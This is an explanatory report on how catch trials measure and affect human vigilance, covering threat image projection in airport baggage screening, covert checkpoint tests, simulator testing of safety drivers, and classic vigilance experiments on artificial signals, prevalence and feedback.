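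The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) is reconsidering how TIP should work because of automated detection. It is reviewing its TIP requirements for cabin and hold baggage. It is also preparing a paper on TIP for software that detects prohibited items by itself, and for "image on alarm" screening, in which people see only the images that the software has flagged.

The change affects what a catch trial can measure. If every planted threat comes with an alarm, as on the CTX 5000, the trials measure whether screeners confirm correct alarms, but not whether they would notice a threat that the software missed. Automation complacency leads screeners to overlook such threats, so testers have to plant some threats without an alarm to measure it. This is impossible in image-on-alarm screening, because the screener never sees bags that the software has passed.

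### The choices behind a program

The point at which a catch trial inserts its event into live work determines whose performance the trial measures. TIP adds its threat after the X-ray machine has scanned the bag and removes it as soon as the screener presses the button. The result therefore depends on how one person reads one image, apart from any help that person gets. Unlike a covert test, it doesn't show whether the machine produces a clear image of a real gun or whether the colleague who searches the bag would find it.

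More frequent trials provide more data but disrupt screening more. If a screener sees 12,000 bags in half a year, a rate of 1 percent gives about 120 trials and a rate of 4 percent gives 480. Each fake that the screener detects means looking at the same bag twice, and a higher rate also makes threats more common than they are in reality.

Cormier and Fobes expected irregular intervals between fakes to be much more effective than fixed ones, but with their range of 50 to 100 bags, a screener who worked out the rule could relax for about 50 bags after each trial. Giving every bag the same chance of selection prevents this. At a rate of 2.9 percent, there is about a 25 percent chance that another fake will appear within the next ten bags, however recently the last one appeared.

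How difficult the images should be depends on the program's purpose. Comparing screeners' skill requires images of medium difficulty, because an image that everyone catches or everyone misses shows no difference between screeners. Cormier and Fobes made medium difficulty a criterion for their separate tests. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

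Easy images are more useful for testing whether screeners are paying attention. A screener who misses an obvious gun was probably not looking, whereas one who misses a bomb hidden among dense electronics may have searched carefully and failed to recognize it. The 1993 complacency experiment relied on the same logic.

A single TIP hit rate mixes skill and attention, but airports already have the data to partly separate them. Riz à Porta and colleagues used a year of one airport's records to calculate how often screeners had missed each stored threat. Each threat had been projected 376 times on average. An airport could use such figures to identify the threats that almost everyone catches and report a separate hit rate for them. Since each screener would miss few of these threats, the airport would need to collect results over a long period before drawing conclusions about one person.

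The images should also contain no clue, other than the threat itself, that they are part of a test. Screeners at one airport judged about a third of a sample of TIP images to be unrealistic in some way. Cormier and Fobes planned to check for such clues by comparing inserted images of harmless bags with passengers' bags that had also caused a false machine alarm. If screeners declared the inserted bags suspect more often, something in the images was probably revealing that they were tests. To find out whether screeners remembered images, the FAA team also planned to show them 16, half of which they had seen about three weeks earlier, and ask how sure they were that they had seen each one before.

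Staff generally know that a TIP program exists, as the screeners at the European airport did. An airport could hardly keep it secret, because a message follows every trial. The measurement depends on screeners not knowing which bag will carry the next projected threat image.

The immediate message is practically unavoidable at a checkpoint, because without it staff would stop a passenger and search for a gun that was never there. But Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. They should conclude the opposite, because an object that looks like a bomb and is not a fake must really be in the bag. Frequent covert tests help by giving screeners a reason to expect real objects.

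The last decision is how to protect the real task during a test. TIP does this with the second look at the bag, since a fake gun might cover a real knife or draw attention away from it. Cormier and Fobes also planned to check that TIP did not slow the flow of baggage and that only authorized staff could access its settings. For explosive detection dogs, the 2026 amendment to the EU rules requires training at random times during a dog's deployment, to measure how well it detects approved training aids. The dog works in its normal surroundings, but the training must use items that have already passed screening, so a poor performance does not let an unchecked item through.

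### Why vehicles and aircraft need simulators

A fake threat in an X-ray image is easy to remove because it exists only on the screen. The real bag can wait on the belt for a second look, and missing the fake does not let anything dangerous onto an aircraft.

Suppose instead that a company tested the safety drivers of its self-driving cars by making a car drift out of its lane on a public road. The danger would be real as soon as the drift began. If the driver did not react, something else would have to steer the car back within a few seconds, and a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 meters every second. That backup would have to be more dependable than the driver, and a company that had one would need the driver much less. Even a driver who noticed the drift could cause an accident by swerving or braking too hard.

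A safer option is to falsify the readings operators see and leave the machine alone. This could work in a control room, where staff see the equipment mainly through their screens, as long as the tester could remove the false reading before anyone acted on it. It is riskier in an aircraft, because a pilot who responded correctly to a fake engine fault might shut down a healthy engine. It is little use for testing whether drivers watch the road, because they see the road directly and not through a screen.

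Simulators let researchers stage these failures safely, including ones they could not create in real traffic, such as the highway emergency in De Waard and colleagues' experiment. A simulator can also present the same failure to every participant and repeat it as often as necessary.

The FAA's separate tests served a similar purpose for screeners. They ran on the real scanner when it was not processing baggage, and everyone in the main test saw the same images.

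But people in a simulator know that someone is testing them and that something will probably go wrong. The driver in the Tempe crash would have been very unlikely to stream a television show during a half-hour simulator test. A good simulator result shows that a driver can notice a failure and take over in time. To learn whether the driver still watches the road after months of uneventful trips, an employer needs evidence from the job itself, such as video from inside the car.

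## How well catch-trial scores measure the detection of real threats

An operator who catches 20 planted events out of 20 may still miss a good many real ones. If the operator's true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching $n$ events in a row is $(1-m)^n$. To put an upper limit on $m$ with 95 percent confidence, a tester finds the miss rate at which a perfect score would occur only 5 percent of the time:

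$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an operator catches all 20 test events, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on their true miss rate is about 14 percent. Someone who misses one event in ten would still get a perfect score about 12 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to 5 percent takes 59 events, all caught, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. If the operator catches only 19 out of 20, the limit rises to about 22 percent.

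These limits assume that the planted events are equally hard to notice and that the operator's attention stays the same. They also apply only to events like the planted ones. If real failures are harder to notice, an operator with a low miss rate on the test can have a high one at work. A useful score has to be reliable, so that it ranks people similarly when they retake the test, and valid, so that it predicts how they perform on the real task.

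Airports can check both properties better than most employers can, because threat image projection (TIP) gives them hundreds of scored trials per screener, and many also run covert tests with real prohibited items.

### How many trials it takes to rank people

Scores differ between people partly because some people are better at the task and partly by chance, for example because one screener happened to get easier images. Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people:

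$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the errors. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the variance reflects real differences and 20 percent is noise.

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers often split each person's trials into two halves and correlate the two scores across people. This gives the reliability of a test half as long as the real one. A longer test is more reliable because chance errors average out, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

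$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

The formula assumes that trials are comparable, which may not hold for TIP, because every image combines a threat with a different bag and a screener's ability can change over the six months in which an airport collects the results. Buser and colleagues tested the formula on the four years of records from the European airport described earlier. They paired each screener's consecutive trials, drew a number of pairs at random and put one trial from each pair into each of two groups. They then correlated the two groups across screeners, repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the results. In all eight half-year periods, the reliabilities for tests of different lengths closely matched the formula's predictions.

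In the first half-year, 93 trials gave a reliability of 0.7. Solving the formula for $k$ shows how many it takes to reach 0.8:

$$k = \frac{r_k\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-r_k)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 1.71,$$

which makes about 159 trials. For 0.9, $k$ is about 3.86, which makes about 359. Buser and colleagues give 159 and 357, and the small difference comes from rounding.

How reliable the scores need to be depends on how an employer uses them. By the usual standards in psychological testing, a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. The table shows how many trials each level required at the airport and what share of screeners had fewer than that.

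| Half-year | Trials for 0.7 | Screeners with fewer | Trials for 0.8 | Screeners with fewer | Trials for 0.9 | Screeners with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2015 | 93 | 16% | 159 | 25% | 357 | 52% |
| July–December 2017 | 112 | 16% | 191 | 21% | 429 | 50% |
| January–June 2019 | 189 | 53% | 324 | 82% | 728 | 100% |

Even in the first period, a quarter of the screeners had too few trials to support a decision about them individually. By the last period, four out of five did, partly because there were fewer trials per screener. Buser and colleagues' figures for excluded data imply an average of about 340 trials per screener in the first half-year and just under 200 in the last. According to the airport, more screeners were working part of the time in other areas or on new X-ray systems that the study left out.

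### When nearly everyone scores well

The number of trials needed for reliable scores also doubled, because screeners' scores became more alike. For the first five half-years, the average hit rate was below 90 percent, and about 100 trials were enough for a reliability of 0.7. The average then rose further and produced a ceiling effect, in which so many people score close to the maximum that their scores can no longer be used to tell them apart.

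The random error shrank over the four years, but the true differences between screeners shrank more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that screeners' true hit rates average 85 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 then takes about 80 trials per screener. If the average rises to 92 percent and the standard deviation falls to 3 points, the error variance per trial drops by about 40 percent, but the variance between screeners drops by 75 percent, so the same reliability takes about 190 trials.

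Buser and colleagues could not tell why the hit rate rose. Screeners may have improved through experience and training, the airport may have hired better screeners, or screeners may have learned to recognize the stored threats. The rise would be good news in the first two cases, but in the third it would reflect a flaw in the test.

A ceiling effect, where most people score near the maximum, matters less for some purposes than for others. Reliability describes how well a score separates people, so it falls when everyone is equally good, even if each score is quite precise. An employer who wants to pick out the best screeners needs high reliability, but one who only wants to check that each person meets a minimum standard should look at the margin of error.

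Suppose the minimum hit rate is 80 percent and all images are equally hard. On 100 trials, a screener whose true hit rate is 85 percent will score below the minimum about 7 percent of the time, and one whose true hit rate is 75 percent will pass about 15 percent of the time. An airport with 500 screeners at the 85 percent level would mistakenly send about 35 of them to retraining every half-year. With 345 trials, the average number per screener in the study, the better screener's chance of failing falls to about 0.5 percent and the weaker screener's chance of passing falls to about 2 percent.

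Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion about cabin baggage. They compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. Among 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven months. Among 74 screeners of hold baggage, it was 0.70 for one month and 0.94 for sixteen. Each correlation estimates the reliability of half the data, and Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for that. The Spearman–Brown correction gives a reliability of about 0.50 for seven months of cabin data and about 0.82 for one month of hold data, so the cabin scores are still much less reliable.

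They offered two explanations for it. The cabin library was easy, and the screeners had worked with it for several weeks before the study, so most scored near the maximum from the start. The two systems also worked differently. The hold system used whole-bag images, with each of 64 bombs packed into eight bags of graded difficulty, while the cabin system projected threats at random positions, which makes some trials much harder than others and adds noise.

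The 2005 data fit both explanations, because the library that used stored bags was also the harder one. The newer results favor the first, because the European airport also used projected threats and its scores were reasonably reliable as long as the images were hard enough. Random positions add noise, but a few hundred trials can average it out. When nearly everyone catches nearly every threat, adding trials improves reliability very slowly.

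### Comparing scores with covert tests

A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, screeners could become good at recognizing fakes without getting better at finding real weapons. To check for this, Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with covert tests at the same airport. They left out tests with items hidden on the body, because the X-ray screener never sees those.

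For each covert test, the study calculated the screener's TIP hit rate over the half-year before and the half-year after it. The article's description of the analysis counts 1,184 tests of 468 screeners, but elsewhere it gives 1,194 tests and 474 screeners, and its counts for the different types of item add up to 1,483. The odds ratio for the main result is 1.463 in the table and 1.481 in the text. The table's value is probably correct, because it agrees with the other numbers there.

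Screeners passed 79 percent of the covert tests on average. The odds of passing were 1.463 times as high for a screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher. If a screener with an average hit rate passes 79 percent of the tests, one whose hit rate is a standard deviation above average would pass about 85 percent, and one whose hit rate is a standard deviation below would pass about 72 percent. The estimate adjusts for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

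This difference between groups of screeners is real, but it is a weak guide to what one screener will do in one test. The correlation between a TIP score and the result of a single covert test is only about 0.16. It could not be very high in any case, because a single pass or fail depends heavily on chance. Even a screener who catches 85 percent of items fails about one test in seven.

Part of the link that Buser and colleagues found could also reflect how readily screeners flag bags. Neither measure counts false alarms, so a screener who flags more bags will do better on both. Screeners differ greatly in how often they flag ordinary bags, with rates from 0 to 19 percent in the cabin data of Hofer and Schwaninger, though some of those flags will have been justified. This hardly matters to an airport that wants to know who stops weapons, since a flag stops a gun whatever the reason for it.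 It does matter for deciding whom to train, because a screener who flags too few bags needs different help from one who cannot recognize a bomb.

TIP scores are a better guide to ranking than to the actual detection rate. Hit rates were higher on TIP than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 percent on TIP should not be expected to find 90 percent of real threats. The gap does not necessarily mean that screeners pay less attention to real bags, because a covert test is passed only if staff also find the item when they search the bag. If a screener flags 88 percent of the bags that contain a weapon and a colleague finds the weapon in 90 percent of those, the checkpoint catches 79 percent.

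Earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, gave officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) a tablet test with 72 simulated X-ray images. Officers who did well on it were faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. The study included both TIP and covert test results, which, according to Buser and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in a second. Mitroff and colleagues concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear. On a poster about the study, they disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that assesses security staff, which gave them an interest in how well the tablet test performed.

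The two earlier correlations, one of 0.31 and one near zero, may be consistent with the later result. If most officers in a data set have taken only a few covert tests, or if nearly all score above 90 percent on TIP, chance can easily hide a modest correlation. The European study deserves more weight because it had far more data and accounted for the difficulty of each test, although it covers only one airport.

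### Unrealistic images

TIP scores would lose their value if screeners caught the fake threats only because they look artificial. The ethnographer Chiara Bassetti had reported that this sometimes happens, and in 2022 Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how often TIP images look wrong. They interviewed nine screeners, who described threats in odd positions but no giveaways outside the image, such as a noise or a delay. They then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 TIP images from one airport.

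The raters found that the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, in 17 percent of the images (a placement artifact) and lay at an odd angle to everything around it in 15 percent (an alignment artifact). About 24 percent of the images had at least one of these artifacts. The raters also thought that 26 percent showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34 percent had an artifact or an implausible scenario. The share was 65 percent for trays of loose items, compared with 8 percent for threats projected into a bag or suitcase.

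These ratings probably overstate how much a working screener notices. The raters had an hour of instruction on what to look for, took as long as they liked, and could press a button to put a red frame around the threat. But an artifact might draw a screener's eye without the screener being aware of it, and the ratings would not measure that.

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) later measured how image artifacts affect detection. In the experiment, 83 screeners searched the same 600 images. A quarter of the images contained a threat, and others had the threat removed. Objects that seemed to pass through each other made no difference to detection, but threats shown at an odd angle were easier to find.

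They attribute this to the two flaws becoming visible at different times. A screener can notice an unusual angle before recognizing the object. But the screener can notice that a bomb appears to pass through a shoe only after seeing the bomb as a separate object, and by then has probably already found it.

Without the alignment artifact (an odd angle), screeners would miss the images that had one an estimated 6.5 percentage points more often. Since about one image in six had one, removing them all would raise the overall miss rate by about 1.1 points, from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The airport's screeners had caught 88 percent of the fakes at work, far more than they could have caught by looking only for odd angles.

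The 1.1-point figure is an estimate from a statistical model. Artifacts were not randomly assigned to images, and images with artifacts also tended to show simpler bags, so the estimate depends on how well the model separates the two effects. It is also an average, and a few screeners could rely on artifacts much more than others do. But even if the true effect were three times as large, it would matter much less than the other reason TIP is too easy.

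Threat image projection (TIP) often puts a threat into the image of a nearly empty tray, where it is easy to see, while a real attacker would presumably hide it among other things. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images with simple contents, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. An airport that reports a TIP hit rate of 88 percent might therefore expect a rate closer to 78 percent for threats in reasonably full bags, before allowing for any attempt to disguise them.

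An airport could correct most of this by having the software choose fuller bags more often. Only 6 percent of the 2025 experiment's images with at least medium complexity had artifacts, so the change would also remove most of the visible flaws. Both studies advise against leaving out simple trays altogether because, according to the 2022 study, screeners who never encountered a threat in a tray of loose items might stop looking carefully at trays.

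Every screener at an airport gets roughly the same mix of easy and hard images, so the scores can still show which screeners are better and whether the group is improving. But because the average is inflated, the scores should not be used to state what share of real weapons gets through.

### Covert tests as a measure in their own right

A covert test avoids the problem of unrealistic images because it uses a real object in the bag. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the quality control team followed a protocol to choose an item and its hiding place, then gave the item to an auditor posing as a passenger. The team recorded the item type, hiding place, checkpoint, machine, time and difficulty of the test. Afterwards, it discussed the outcome with the screeners involved and reassessed the difficulty from the saved X-ray image.

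Detection depended heavily on the difficulty of the test. The model's coefficients imply that an average screener at the reference checkpoint would find a gun in about 82 percent of the easiest tests, 61 percent of the middle group and 35 percent of the hardest. This range is much wider than the gap between good and poor screeners. Hindsight could explain some of it but is unlikely to explain all of it. The team already knew the outcome when they made the second assessment, and an item that a screener has just missed may look harder.

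The people who design the tests therefore largely determine the average detection rate, so a covert test result means little unless the reader knows how hard the tests were. Using the figures above, the same screeners doing the same work would have a detection rate of about 58 percent if half the tests were the easiest kind and half the hardest, and 35 percent if all were the hardest.

Covert tests are also too few to judge individuals. The airport's screeners averaged 2.5 tests each over four years. A screener who passed three out of three could still have a true miss rate of up to 63 percent. To estimate one person's detection rate to within 10 percentage points, an airport would need about 64 tests of that person, or 32,000 for a staff of 500. But all 1,184 tests together estimate the airport's average detection rate to within about 2 or 3 points, for the mix of difficulty that its team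 chose.

### The American tests

The best-known covert tests were of TSA checkpoints at US airports. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 out of 70 tests. The figure came from officials who had been briefed on an unpublished report. Government officials confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, which also quotes a department spokesperson as saying that the numbers in these reports never look good.

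If the 70 tests had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from 88 to 99 percent, so with an observed rate of 96 percent the sample size hardly matters. But it is hard to know what the tests were a sample of. ABC wrote of dozens of airports, while The Washington Times (2015) reported in September that the investigators had tested eight, which would average about nine tests at each. If the investigators used the same few hiding methods everywhere, the tests are best seen as repeated measurements of those methods.

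John Roth, the department's inspector general, whose office ran the tests, told Congress that they were designed to test the whole checkpoint under real conditions. He said it would be misleading to suggest that they did not reflect the effectiveness of aviation security. He attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error, and said the results were the same at every airport.

The agreement between airports suggests that inattentive screeners were not the main cause. Attention varies between people and from hour to hour, so lapses should produce some catches and some misses. When nearly every attempt succeeds everywhere, a weakness that all the checkpoints share, in the equipment or the rules, is a more likely explanation. Consistent with this, *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) describes the tests as covering the Automated Target Recognition software as well as the staff.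 This software marks suspicious areas on body-scanner images, so at least some of the tests probably involved objects on the body, which no baggage screener would have seen. The 96 percent figure is therefore not directly comparable with a TIP miss rate of 12 percent.

The testers also had advantages that most people carrying a prohibited item lack. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, called such teams "super terrorists" in 2013, according to *TSA Flunks 96 Percent of Undercover Security Tests* (Tennant, 2015), published in the conservative magazine The New American. Pistole had an obvious interest in making the tests sound hard, but his description is compatible with Roth's. The tests may accurately show what a well-prepared attacker could do while providing very little evidence of how often screeners miss a pocket knife that a passenger forgot to unpack.

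In 2017 the inspector general's office (DHS OIG) tested checkpoints again. Its unclassified summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports weaknesses in screener performance and equipment but gives no failure rate. Press reports gave differing, unofficial figures. Mass (2017), also in The New American, cited US broadcasters in reporting failures more than half the time, and *‘Disturbing’: TSA fails around 80% of undercover tests* (2017), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, put the figure at around 80 percent. The TSA accepted the findings, and International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* mentions eight recommendations.

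Even if both figures are right, the drop in the failure rate from 96 to 80 percent doesn't show that screeners improved, because the second round may have used different items, hiding places and airports. At the European airport, moving from the hardest tests to the middle group would have cut the failure rate by about 26 percentage points without any change in the screeners.

Later audits have not made a comparison possible. A US Government Accountability Office report (GAO, 2019) describes the TSA's own covert tests as a key method for identifying possible vulnerabilities, but omits the results, which are classified or sensitive. According to GAO, the TSA had itself found deficiencies in its testing process in 2015 and still had no deadlines for fixing the weaknesses that the tests uncovered. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again lists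 problems with screeners, procedures and equipment.

Tests that look for vulnerabilities should change whenever the testers think of a new way to get past screening, and concentrate on the methods most likely to work. Tests that measure whether screening is improving should instead use the same items and hiding places each year, at randomly chosen times and checkpoints. An agency can run both kinds of test, but it has to keep their results separate.

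## Whether catch trials make people more attentive

A test can measure attention accurately without improving it. The FAA expected threat image projection (TIP) to do both. Planted events might improve attention in three ways. They make targets more common, which gives operators more reason to expect one. They allow feedback, because the tester knows the right answer and can tell operators when they miss a target. And operators who know about the tests may look harder because a lapse could be detected.

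TIP combines all of these, so even a clear improvement under it would not show which of them was responsible. An employer designing a program needs to know that. If frequency matters most, the trials have to be common. If knowing about the tests is enough, a few unpredictable ones will do. If feedback matters most, there is little point in scoring people without telling them the result.

### Artificial signals

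The idea of planting signals to keep operators alert goes back at least to 1959, when Garvey, Taylor and Newlin of the US Naval Research Laboratory published *The Use of "Artificial Signals" to Enhance Monitoring Performance*. Their artificial signals looked the same as the real ones. In *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, Bergum and Lehr (1963) were not surprised that such signals help, because to the operator they are just more frequent signals.

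Bergum and Lehr tried artificial signals that nobody could mistake for real ones. National Guard trainees spent 135 minutes in soundproof booths, watching a light move around a ring of 20 lamps, and pressed a button when a lamp failed to come on, which happened 12 times an hour. Some trainees also had to respond to a bright indicator in the middle of the ring or switch off a loud tone. They caught no more real signals than a control group, and tended to do slightly worse, so having something extra to respond to was not enough to keep them watching the lamps.

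*Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes a 1964 experiment by Wilkinson in which artificial signals identical to the real ones did better. People had to tell tones lasting 0.5 seconds from tones lasting 0.37 seconds. Adding 40 artificial signals improved detection of the real ones, and feedback improved it further. False alarms also rose. Another group heard artificial tones of a different length, but accounts of that group's results conflict, so the experiment does not show whether dissimilar signals can help.

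In 1968, Baker and O'Hanlon tested something closer to a reminder. During a 90-minute task, a second display occasionally lit up beside the main one. In two of the groups, two real signals always appeared during the next 14 events. People in these groups were more likely to catch the first signal after the reminder than signals at other times, perhaps because they had learned that signals would soon follow it. Over the whole session, they did no better than people who never saw the reminder.

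The psychologists Baker and Broadbent offered an explanation of why planted signals might help. An operator who misses a signal concludes that signals are rarer than they are, demands more evidence before reporting the next one, and so misses more. In Broadbent's version, as Reece presents it, the operator reports a signal only when the evidence is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a signal as from a harmless item, where

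$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

and $p$ is the share of items that the operator expects to be signals. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly, which they seldom are, but it shows how strongly expectations can matter. If 2 percent of items are signals, $\beta$ is 49. If artificial signals raise the share to 10 percent, it falls to 9.

In *Experimental analysis of artificial signal type and performance feedback delivery schedule* (Prakash, 2000), 82 students did a two-hour monitoring task in which real signals had a probability of 2 percent and artificial ones, where present, 8 percent. Artificial signals identical to the real ones significantly raised the number of real signals that students caught. The overall effect of immediate feedback was on false alarms.

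Reece's own experiment also supports the explanation. In a visual task, she kept the share of real signals constant but increased the share of artificial ones as the session went on. Participants' criterion stayed steady, and the usual decline in detection disappeared.

But expectation can't explain the whole vigilance decrement. A short rest restores performance, although the operator learns nothing from it about how common signals are. Reece also cites a 1967 experiment by Simpson in which more than half of the items were signals. On Broadbent's account, people should have become more willing to report signals, but they became less willing.

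### The sonar experiments

Sonar operators listen or watch for faint traces of ships and submarines, and can go days or weeks without a target. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) describes four experiments that tested whether planted signals and feedback would keep people alert. Participants detected targets much faster with them, and the advantage generally grew as the watch went on. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators and prototype displays from an advanced system.

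Participants also spent significantly more time looking at the search display. This is the best evidence in these early studies that planted signals can increase attention and not just willingness to report targets, which can rise without people looking more often. Mackie and colleagues showed that the higher signal rate alone did not account for the benefit.

The participants also became more willing to report targets. False alarms rose modestly, though people quickly recognized and reported most of them as mistakes. Mackie and colleagues considered this increase acceptable in exchange for faster detection. Their main results are for planted signals and feedback together, so they support the combination rather than either one alone.

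It is less clear whether the benefit survives in ordinary service. Thirteen years later, Arrabito, Abel and Lam reviewed this and other remedies in *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* and described them as laboratory techniques whose value in operations was still unknown. They put a watch on a ship or submarine at 8 to 12 hours, far longer than most experiments.

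### What a higher hit rate can mean

Planted signals can raise the hit rate by making people report targets more readily, recognize them better, or look more often. The table shows how each change would affect the results of a hypothetical operator who handles 10,000 items, 10 of which are targets.

| Operator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
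| Sees every item, cautious | 60% | 4.0% | 2.0 | 6 | 400 |
| Sees every item, readier to report | 80% | 12.3% | 2.0 | 8 | 1,230 |
| Sees every item, better at recognizing targets | 80% | 4.0% | 2.6 | 8 | 400 |
| Readier to report, but looks at only half of the items | 40% | 6.2% | 1.3 | 4 | 620 |

If the cautious operator becomes more willing to report, the hit rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, but sensitivity ($d'$), the ability to tell bombs from laptops, stays at 2.0. The operator finds two more targets and raises about 830 more false alarms. This can be worthwhile when a missed target is a bomb and a false alarm leads to a few minutes of searching.

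If the operator in the last row starts looking at every item, both rates double and match those in the second row. So a joint rise in hits and false alarms can also mean that someone is paying more attention. The calculated $d'$ rises from 1.3 to 2.0, although the operator recognizes targets no better than before. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to record how much people look, as Mackie and colleagues did.

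### When targets are rare

The prevalence effect can be large. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

Later work by Wolfe and other colleagues traced the effect mainly to a change of criterion, with little change in sensitivity. Wolfe and Van Wert reported in 2010 that people also give up a search sooner when targets are rare. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed, but short periods with many targets and full feedback worked. People kept the better criterion for a while after the targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

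Newly trained airport screeners showed the same pattern. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 of them on simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5 percent of the bags contained a threat and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received full feedback and detected a larger share of the threats. In a fifth block, with few threats and no feedback, they did better than in the first three and were more willing to call a bag suspicious.

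This supports short bursts of practice more directly than it supports TIP. The European airport described earlier planted threats in 2.9 percent of bags, a rate considered rare in these experiments. TIP at that rate may still be much better than nothing, since real bombs are far rarer. But screeners would still see threats much less often than participants did when the experiments found the best detection.

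In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) reported the closest medical equivalent of TIP. They slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a hospital breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers (15 of 50) during normal work and 12 percent (6 of 50) in the later session.

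The difference probably isn't all due to prevalence. In the review session, radiologists knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect a patient's care. Knowing either of these things could change how readily they report a suspicious shadow or how long they search for one.

Evans and colleagues kept the insertion rate low so that it would hardly change how often radiologists saw cancer. The inserted cases were therefore a good measure of normal performance, but could do little to improve it by making cancer seem more common. A program meant to change people's expectations has to insert far more cases, and its scores then measure how people perform during the program.

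### Feedback

Feedback helps in many vigilance experiments, but the results depend on what it tells people and what the experimenter measures. Annett and Clarkson (1964), in *The Use of Cuing in Training Tasks*, compared several ways of training people to detect a faint sound. One group saw a light flash just before each signal. Another got feedback after each response on whether it was correct. When tested after training, the people who had seen the light caught more signals and made fewer false responses, whereas feedback increased both correct and false responses.

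Annett and Clarkson's result suggests that people need clear examples to learn what a target looks or sounds like, and that telling them whether each answer was right may mainly change how readily they respond. Screeners already get such examples in training courses. TIP gives them another after a miss if the software shows where the threat was.

Live catch trials also give incomplete feedback, because screeners learn about every planted threat but not about the real ones they miss. Arrabito and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiener in which detection improved as people received more feedback. However, people with partial feedback made more false alarms than those with full feedback or none.

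Bergum and Lehr found no significant benefit from feedback. They told one group of trainees about every hit and miss, told a second group about half of them, and told a third nothing. Groups given more feedback did better during the hour of feedback, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in a later 90-minute session without feedback. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

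In *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) tried to separate the information in feedback from its power to motivate. Participants watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and responded when the digits were equal or differed by one. Some saw their response time and whether they had scored a hit, a miss or a false alarm. Others saw a happy or angry face, and control groups received neutral feedback or none. Among the 119 people in the analysis, those who received detailed information responded faster than those who received no feedback. No kind of feedback changed accuracy, sensitivity or criterion.

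The task was probably too easy to show much else. Hits increased and false alarms fell during the session, the opposite of a vigilance decrement, so there was no decline for feedback to prevent. Diaz and Hancock also cite their earlier review, which found that feedback about accuracy tends to improve detection but slow people down, while feedback about speed does the reverse. To help operators catch more failures, a program should therefore report their hits and misses and be careful about praising quick responses.

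### Knowing about the test

Bergum and Lehr also ran the best of these older experiments on the effect of being checked. They told some trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would occasionally visit the booth to observe them. Each of these trainees was visited about four times in 135 minutes. The visitor stayed until at least one signal had occurred and pointed out any that the trainee missed.

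These trainees made about 36 percent as many errors as trainees who worked unobserved. Bergum and Lehr calculated that the equivalent figure was 41 percent for an earlier experiment by Fraser, in which the experimenter stayed in the room, and 69 percent for trainees who worked in pairs. The tasks were not identical, so the ranking is only a rough guide, but supervision had one of the largest effects in the series of 14 experiments.

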